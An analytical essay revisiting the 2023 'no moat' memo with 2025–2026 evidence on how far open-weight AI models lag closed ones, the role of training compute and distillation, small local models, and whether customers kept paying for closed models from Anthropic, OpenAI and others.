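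This is at the short end of an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 rivalled the leading closed models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later. But good general scores are weak evidence of hacking ability. The lag seems to vary by subject, though it was also about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

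### Who trains the leading open models

The models that impressed Sernau had 13 billion parameters, and hobbyists and university groups adapted them for a few hundred dollars. The models that now keep the lag short are much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many, and uses about 104 billion of them per token, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even compressed to four bits per weight, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of 40 top gaming graphics cards combined. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*.

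The computation used for training has grown in proportion. Epoch estimates that Llama 2 13B, the 2023 successor to the model Sernau wrote about, took 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 36 times as many. K3.1 Pro almost certainly took even more, since it uses over three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion according to the website Miraflow.

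Few organisations can pay for this. Moonshot reportedly closed a $500 million funding round in December 2025 and was soon raising more at a $4.8 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, DeepSeek and the delivery company Meituan, had models of 1.6 trillion parameters by the summer of 2026. Ergo came from a team that Amazon had set up 11 months earlier.

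Epoch found no lag in only one case, Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta spent heavily on training it. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and then gave the weights away. After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, only through a programming interface in April 2026. An open version, Muse Spark Open, scored 28.1 on Amazon's held-out tasks, less than half of Ergo's score. The lag therefore depends partly on whether a handful of executives choose to release their models' weights.

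Part of what Sernau described did happen at these companies. He had objected to training every new model from scratch, and Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training the existing K3 with large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. The improvements accumulated, but inside the company that owned the base model and had the hardware to train it further.

### How advances spread

Companies with far less computing power than the leaders have still stayed within months of them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). According to the essay, the poorer companies probably don't keep up by out-inventing the richer ones, which can run more experiments and, because they pay much higher salaries, probably employ the best researchers.

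They can copy, though, because researchers talk to one another and change jobs, as Sernau had said Google's did, and a published result shows everyone else that the thing is possible. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several other companies had reasoning models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which a leading company jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes.

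Copying helps the leaders too, because researchers move from poorer companies to richer ones and open developers publish their methods. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report and parts of its training and serving software, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Anyone at OpenAI or Google can read such releases, and Emad Mostaque argued in 2023 that closed models would stay ahead for this reason. Copying also takes time, since even a company that understood a new model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own.

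Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps the follower much more than the leader. According to Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with Claude, and made similar accusations against DeepSeek and MiniMax. Epoch's essay estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens in their 2023 experiments, which found that imitation improved style and little else.

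With more data and better models to imitate, models trained by imitation now gain real ability. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. The 14-billion-parameter version, about the size of the memo's models, solved 69.7% of problems from a hard school mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, which demand more knowledge, at 59.1% against 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% and 33.8% on the two tests.

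From this and similar cases, Epoch's essay tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, and a leading company can prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it private. Developers who rely on distillation have to wait for someone else's model, so distillation can shorten the lag but is unlikely to end it.

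### Models that run on one graphics card

Kimi K3.1 Pro is open, but hardly anyone could run it at home. A fairer test of what Sernau said about laptops is how far models that fit on one gaming graphics card lag behind the best models. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is six to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters with weights compressed to four bits each, and still have room for the text the model is processing.

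The lag varied with the measure. It was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, a little over seven months on two sets of exam questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Human judges had made small models look nearly equal to ChatGPT in 2023, but Epoch used LM Arena scores corrected for style. Epoch warned that developers are especially likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

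By this measure Sernau was right that ordinary people would soon have very capable models on their own machines. In July 2025 a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74% on the graduate-level science questions, almost the same as OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier. Most of the small models on Epoch's list came from large companies, including Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI itself. One exception was s1-32B, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made by fine-tuning an Alibaba model. This raised the model's score on those questions from about 47% to 60%. It was the sort of cheap improvement Sernau had in mind, but it started from a model that Alibaba had paid to train.

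## Whether customers kept paying for closed models

Sernau predicted that people "will not pay for a restricted model" once free ones were comparable. Continued sales of closed models would prove him wrong only if customers were paying for reasons other than better quality.

Open models are not always free to use either. Many businesses pay a hosting company to run one for them, so they are choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one.

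### What the closed companies sold

Closed models sold very well. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had already overtaken OpenAI in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*).

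OpenAI's sales then grew by about half in the third quarter before levelling off. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure. Still, customers were paying OpenAI at a rate of tens of billions of dollars a year when they could have downloaded open models instead.

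Most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses that have good reason to shop around. Sacra, a private research firm, reports that just over 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 in the year to September, brought in 74% of its revenue. That is an average of about $2.2 million each. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the revenue comes from the tokens customers use and a smaller part from subscriptions. A customer can therefore reduce its bill quickly by sending some of its work to a cheaper model.

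### What open models cost and how much people use them

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) treats Sernau's memo as the best-known statement of the view that AI is becoming a commodity. Nagle and Yue studied five months of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the money, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. Open models are cheap largely because anyone can sell access to them. According to the paper, 16 companies competed to host DeepSeek-V3 in September 2025, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

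OpenRouter accounted for roughly 1% of spending on running language models, and its traffic excludes ChatGPT subscriptions, direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and models people run on their own machines. Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, since the point of the service is to switch between models. If so, closed models probably had an even larger share elsewhere in 2025, at least among customers who pay someone else to run their models.

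By the summer of 2026 open models had gained a great deal of volume. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, put them at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in June, counting only the models he could classify. For the same month, Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives a much lower share on a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel:

| Source | Where and when | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
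|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter, June 2026 | 69% | – |
| Constellation Research | Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |

The gap between the two services in June 2026 suggests that neither service's share represents the whole market. On Vercel, Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, and it earned at least 13 times as much per token as the open models.

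Open models' low share of spending is weaker evidence against Sernau than it looks. If hosting companies compete the price of open models down to the cost of running them, those models will never bring in much money, even if they handle most of the usage. His prediction depends on whether they take business from the closed companies, and so far both have grown. After the release of DeepSeek-R1, weekly use of the leading American companies' closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), while use of open models grew even faster.

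Hosting companies also handle far more tokens than OpenRouter does. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that one of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that OpenRouter was handling about 100 trillion tokens a month in May, which Fireworks would process in two and a half days. Cloutier and colleagues also said that Fireworks handled twice the volume of OpenAI's API, but their OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT and dates from the end of March, nearly five months before their report.

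The best open models are no longer so cheap. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the leading open model three points behind the leading closed one on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5, at 30% of the price. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla believes was the first increase in the list price of an open model. DeepSeek also became OpenRouter's most requested developer that month, ahead of Google.

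### Why buyers paid more

Some customers paid more for models that scored worse. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba's open Qwen3 235B answered 75% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 67%. Qwen also did better on programming problems, at about a tenth of the price, but people on OpenRouter used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimated that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with similar scores and a similar price. They calculated that customers worldwide would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had all switched from closed models to open ones that were better and cheaper. They extrapolated that figure from about 1% of the market, so it is only a rough estimate.

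These look like exactly the cases in which Sernau expected people to stop paying. But the comparison measures quality by public benchmarks, and open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen. Some customers who chose GPT-4.1 may have tried both and found it better for their own work. Nagle and Yue could not separate this from other possible reasons, such as brand trust, the trouble of switching, and reluctance to use a Chinese model.

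Closed models' remaining lead is probably worth a lot for difficult work. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, concedes that Claude Fable 5 beat Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional tasks, which means graders should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A company that would otherwise pay a lawyer or an engineer will usually care more about getting the work right than about saving a few dollars on tokens.

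Some evidence suggests that price matters little. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this figure comes from comparing different models, and expensive models are generally better, which hides some of the effect of price. We can't tell from it what would happen if one company cut its prices and its competitors did not.

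Customers also pay for the software around the model. Cloutier and colleagues attribute their preference for Fable over Kimi K3 partly to Anthropic's products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and partly to the limits of benchmarks. They had also found, comparing two closed models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but was not better to use, because Anthropic had put more work into the program that lets the model act on a computer. By 2026 a good agent needed a lot of well-made software as well as a capable model.

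Convenience was another reason to keep paying for closed models. Of the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects built on open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The developers' most common complaints about open models were computing costs, security and compliance, maintenance, and the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said performance was not good enough. Companies that sell closed models usually include the security certifications that large customers require, whereas a business running an open model may have to arrange them itself. Mozilla has an interest in making open models look easy to use, so its finding that they are not is fairly credible.

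Habit, which Lambert expected to protect ChatGPT, is harder to measure, but it seems to have little effect on developers. In Borri and colleagues' data, which run from January 2024 to April 2026, the average OpenRouter account used more than five models, and 70% of users bought from at least two providers. The rise of open models on OpenRouter within a year also suggests that these users were slow to switch rather than unwilling. People who use ChatGPT for everyday questions, such as recipes, may be much more loyal, but this data doesn't cover them.

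### Whether revenue proves a moat

High sales alone don't prove that a company has a moat, because they may be neither profitable nor lasting.

Anthropic is the best case for a moat. It charged far more than the open alternatives, and its revenue still grew twelvefold in a year. It reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Nolan notes that this included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The investment-data firm PitchBook thinks the advantage will last. Its *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that Claude Code is so deeply built into the systems companies use to test and release software that swapping the model would not dislodge it.

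Yet customers seem to notice quite quickly when a company's models get worse relative to its competitors'. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown with a period of weaker models, when people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI then had its own disappointment with GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on customers not spending more. If a company's growth depends this heavily on its latest model, it has to regain its advantage with every release.

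OpenAI's flat revenue can also support the opposite view. After a release that early testers publicly criticised, its sales stopped growing but did not fall. Existing customers mostly stayed, at least for two months, as one would expect if habit or switching costs kept them from leaving. Two months is a short time, and many might leave if the next model also disappoints them.

Winning the advantage again is very expensive. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless its AI can take over the work of improving itself. OpenAI is in a worse position, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest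 quarter. Nobody can yet point to years of protected profits, though these losses don't prove that there is no moat, since a company may spend heavily now to earn more later.

Prices have also been falling. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's ability became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, with the price halving every seven or eight months. A company that stopped improving its models would soon have little to charge for. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 prices per million output tokens as $30 for GPT-5.5, $20 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.20 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That amount is small compared with its $5.4 billion growth in revenue, but larger than its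 operating loss.

It is unclear how much of this pressure comes from open models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. But closed companies also undercut one another, and the competitors Forlini discusses most are Anthropic and Google. Amazon's open model Ergo came out in December, too late to explain why OpenAI's sales had stalled in October and November.

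So far, then, there is stronger evidence of a lead that customers will pay for than of a moat. A real test of a moat would be whether a closed company could keep its customers and margins after a year behind the best open models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has been in that position.

### What Google, OpenAI and Meta gave away

Google took part of Sernau's advice. He had asked for small models, and Google came close to that with Gemma, whose weights it publishes. The Gemma models use the same research as Google's closed Gemini models but are small enough to run on phones and single computers. Google also kept selling its large closed models. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters and some restrictions on use, while Epoch AI lists the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro as available only through a programming interface.

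OpenAI did much the same. On 5 August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and two days later it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. On Epoch's index the open model scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. GPT-5 nano, the smallest and weakest version, scored 141.0. The open model was about as capable as the cheapest GPT-5 model OpenAI sold, so OpenAI gave up little by releasing it.

Neither Google nor OpenAI gained the kind of ecosystem Sernau hoped for. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, so Google and OpenAI together had built at most one.

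Meta moved furthest from the memo. Sernau had called it the one clear winner, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open source was the way forward for AI. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, still recommends the essay as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta gave its models away. Less than two years after the essay, Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Epoch scored the model at 155.1, above Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month. Muse Spark could therefore have led the open models if Meta had released its weights.

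Meta also still released an open model, Muse Spark Open. By December 2026 it was releasing the weights of some models and offering its strongest only through an interface, much as Google and OpenAI did. Lambert expects open models to complement strong closed ones. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey already used both.
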